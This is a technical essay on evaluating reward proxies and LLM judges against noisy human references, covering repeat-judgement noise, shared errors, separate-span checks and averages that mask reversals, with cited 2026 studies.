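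Repeating some reference evaluations shows how noisy they are. If each judgement is right with probability b and errors are independent, two judgements of the same pair agree with probability R = b² + (1 − b)², so b = ½ + ½√(2R − 1). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared the same answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and fell to 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. By the formula, a single judgement would be right about 80% of the time overall, 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. Even a perfect proxy would therefore agree with a single human judgement only about 80% of the time. These estimates are rough because participants could also rate the answers as about the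 same.

Taking the majority of three independent judgements raises the reference's accuracy from 85% to 94%, and the proxy, which is right on 90% of pairs, then appears to be right on 85%. But judging each pair three times leaves fewer pairs for the same number of judgements. When the amount of noise is known and corrected for, 90 judgements of different pairs estimate the proxy's accuracy with a standard error of 6.2 points, compared with 7.4 points for 30 pairs judged three times each. Judging most pairs once is therefore better, with only enough repeats to estimate the noise. Repeats are more useful when the order of one particular pair matters, such as the last two policies in a selection.

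People can disagree without anyone making a mistake. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate disagreement caused by lapses of attention from disagreement that arises because people interpret the task differently or must choose one option when several seem reasonable. Collecting more judgements averages out the lapses, but it can't establish a correct order for a pair that people could reasonably rank either way. The researchers also compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic text. When they selected a judge by the usual method, which reduces the human ratings of each text to a single correct label, it performed 34% worse than the judge selected by a method that allows several reasonable ratings. They suggest asking people to mark every option they consider reasonable.

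Discussion can also raise agreement without showing who was right. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports. Their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after they discussed their disagreements, but some annotators may have simply given way rather than corrected a mistake.

The reference can even be worse than chance. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human preferences contradicted the true reward in 60% of comparisons on one control task and 55% on another. Random lapses alone should not push this figure above 50%, so people may have preferred something the reward did not measure. If a reference is right on only 40% of pairs, a perfect proxy would agree with it on only 40%, and a worse proxy would look better.

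A small audit can include about 20 blind repeats. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement in a similar check on 5% of its 1,331 pairs. Twenty repeats can distinguish severe noise from mild noise but cannot measure the noise precisely. If 15 of 20 agree, the reference's accuracy could plausibly be from 62% to 94%. Repeats also cannot reveal a mistake that the reference makes every time.

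### When the proxy and the reference share mistakes

The formula for noise fails if the proxy and the reference tend to be wrong about the same pairs. Throughout the table, the proxy is right on 90 of 100 pairs and the reference on 85, and only the number of shared mistakes changes.

| Both wrong | Only the proxy wrong | Only the reference wrong | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 75% |
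| 1.5 (expected if errors are independent) | 8.5 | 13.5 | 78% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 95% |

A mistake that the proxy and the reference share counts as agreement. If the reference is wrong on 15 of 100 pairs, a proxy that is right on 90% of them can score anywhere from 75% to 95% agreement, depending on how many mistakes the two share. Shared mistakes can also make a worse proxy look better. A proxy that is right on only 70% of pairs, but makes all 15 of the reference's mistakes, scores 85%, while a 90% proxy with independent errors scores 78%.

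The problem is well known in fields that test classifiers against imperfect labels. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that was 80% accurate and a reference that was 90% accurate. The classifier's apparent accuracy was 74% when its errors were independent of the reference's errors and 90% when the two shared errors. In another simulation, a classifier no better than chance had an apparent correlation of up to 0.65 with the truth, because the reference was wrong in 30% of cases and the classifier made the same mistakes.

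Correcting for noise can make the accuracy estimate worse. The earlier formula estimates the proxy's true accuracy at 100% for the third row of the table and 114% for the fourth. The second figure is impossible, so we can at least tell from it that the errors are not independent. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared such corrections for medical tests and found that they all performed poorly in simulations with dependent errors.

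Language models used as judges share many mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared three frontier judges from different companies on pairs of answers with known preferences. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, two judges that are each right on 92% of pairs agree on about 94%, and each also makes about 60% of the other's mistakes. Using models from different companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for the panel in their rubric study, therefore doesn't make the judges' errors independent.

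Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with small open models (average correlation 0.07). A weaker judge of a different kind may therefore catch mistakes that a similar strong judge misses, although it will add many of its own. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause of the shared errors, some of which may be faults in the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the labels, and lists unstated labelling conventions as one possible reason.

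The policy and the reference can share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

### Checking agreement on separate text

The proxy and the reference can also share mistakes because they use the same evidence. In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, Weon and Kang (2026) studied a score that rises as the openings of two models' responses to the same prompt differ more in wording. They tested it against a cheap label, which serves as the reference here, and against a more careful judgement. They measured agreement with AUC, the pairwise accuracy over all pairs of one positive and one negative case, so 0.5 means guessing.

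In the first example, the score was meant to find prompts that one model refuses and the other answers. The first set of labels came from a search for refusal phrases in the first 50 characters of each response, the same text that the score used. The AUC was 0.985 against these labels but only 0.592 against labels from a judge that read the complete responses. When asked how to steal a car, one model began by describing its thinking process and the other began with a refusal. The phrase search counted this as a disagreement, although both models refused in the end. Eleven of the 13 disagreements it found were of this kind. However, the judge was also unreliable. It reported disagreement on 15.6% of prompts in a sample where people found it on 2.8%.

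Weon and Kang therefore ran a more controlled test on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The automatic label now came from searching the text for the known answer, and the careful judgement was about correctness. They kept the score fixed but searched only the text after the first 50 characters.

| Label | AUC of the score |
|---|---|
| Answer search in the same 50 characters | 0.697 |
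| Answer search in the later text only | 0.634 |
| Correctness | 0.513 |

The gap between the cheap label and correctness was 0.184 on the same text and 0.121 on separate text. An opening might predict later text because both depend on whether the response is correct. A shuffle test controlled for this by randomly reassigning the later-text labels among questions with the same correctness verdict and recalculating the gap. This preserved the link between the labels and correctness but broke any other link with the score. The gap was below 0.014 in 95% of the shuffles, so correctness does not explain the 0.121 gap on separate text.

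The score therefore tracked a feature of the wording that continued past the opening, but it separated correct from incorrect responses no better than chance. Stock opening phrases partly explained this, since removing them reduced the remaining gap to 0.070. The original gap fell to 0.045 or less when the score and the label both used at least the first 120 characters.

Without the correctness labels, an AUC of 0.634 on separate text would have looked mildly reassuring, so passing this check does not validate a score. The evidence is also limited. Thirteen of the study's 20 tests were inconclusive, and all 20 used the same two small models. Weon and Kang added five of their rules after seeing results. They built the score as a diagnostic tool and did not train a policy on it.

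A simple check for a small audit is to take 20 random cases where the proxy and the reference agree and evaluate them with a different kind of evidence, such as a person's judgment or an executed program if both are language models. In the last row of the table of shared mistakes, 10 of the 95 agreements are wrong, so 20 checks have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The check will probably miss rare shared mistakes, and it can't detect any that the third evaluation also makes.

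### When the average hides a reversal

Suppose a proxy correctly orders 95% of pairs of short answers but only 30% of pairs of long ones. If 80% of the audited pairs are short and the rest are long, its overall accuracy is 82%, even though it usually scores the worse of two long answers higher. If training then lengthens the answers so that 80% of pairs are long, the same proxy's accuracy falls to 43%.

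An average agreement rate often conceals how differently a judge performs on right and wrong answers. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had language models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted all its answers would be right 80.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, which is only slightly better. By Choi and colleagues' formula, correcting for this judge's errors would take about four times as many human labels as measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy directly.

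The reference can also be an average. Kong and colleagues calculate a robot utility with hand-set weights, so good progress on the task can make up for poor stability. A proxy could agree with this utility and still misjudge stability.

*When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) studies a related problem with averages in a hotel-pricing simulator. Three automatic editors tried to repair a policy that sets room prices according to the time, the remaining rooms and the state of the market. The editors received only summaries of how the policy's prices differed from a benchmark policy's in 12 regions, such as a certain period with many rooms left. They could not see revenue or the benchmark's individual decisions. One editor converted the summaries directly into prices, another used a tree search, and the third was a language model.

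Zhu and Chang tested the repaired policies on 5,000 new episodes and measured their distance from the benchmark in three ways. The pooled distance compares the overall mix of prices across all episodes. The episode distance compares the mix within each episode and averages the results. The benchmark-state distance compares the prices a repaired policy and the benchmark would set in situations the benchmark encountered. All three run from 0 for identical mixes to 2 for mixes with nothing in common.

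| Policy | Revenue per available room | Pooled distance | Episode distance | Benchmark-state distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 102.75 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Direct conversion | 107.90 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Tree search | 98.91 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language model | 108.47 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Benchmark | 108.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tree search produced the policy closest to the benchmark on two of the three distances, but that policy earned less than the one it was meant to repair. As proxies for revenue, the pooled distance ranks three of the six pairs among the first four policies in the wrong order, the benchmark-state distance five, and the episode distance only one. Choosing by pooled distance would cost 9.56 in revenue per room compared with the best repair.

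Pooling can hide differences between a policy and the benchmark. For example, the benchmark might charge 100 on quiet nights and 200 on busy ones, while the policy does the opposite. If the two kinds of night are equally common, both have the same overall mix of prices, so the pooled distance is 0. But if each episode is one night, the episode distance is 2, the maximum.

A control experiment supports the same point. When Zhu and Chang gave the language model summaries with the regions shuffled, the pooled distance was 0.294, almost as good as with the correct summaries, but revenue fell to 94.30. This control used only 200 calls to the language model, while the main run used 2,500. The tree search also had a smaller budget than the language model, although two other automatic searches with nearly the full budget reached revenues of only 93.90 and 99.70. The study covers one simulator and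 one main run. It shows that whole policies can rank differently on different measures, but it does not show that a proxy reverses the order within a particular region.

Zhu and Chang recommend measuring the outcome on new episodes together with several behavioural distances, and never accepting a repair based on one distance alone. They also recommend running the shuffled control to test whether the editor uses the regional information, and using a program to reject edits outside the permitted part of the policy.

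In a small audit of a proxy, the developer can name in advance two or three groups that training is likely to enlarge, such as long answers or difficult tasks, and report the accuracy for each. A random sample usually contains too few pairs from these groups. In the example with short and long answers, a random audit of 30 pairs would contain about six long ones. If the proxy got two of those right, the developer could not tell whether it was reversed on long answers or just guessing, because guessing gets two or fewer right about a third of the time. With 20 long pairs, guessing gets six or fewer right only about 6% of the time.

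Sampling extra pairs from small groups makes the overall estimate less precise. In one of Choi and colleagues' simulations with 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when every group contributed the same number of pairs and 2.46 points when each group contributed in proportion to its size.

This check only finds reversals in groups named in advance, and searching for others afterwards produces false alarms. If a developer divides an audit into 20 groups of six pairs, a proxy that is 82% accurate in every group still has about a one-in-five chance of getting two or fewer right in at least one group. The developer needs new pairs from the same group to confirm a reversal found this way.
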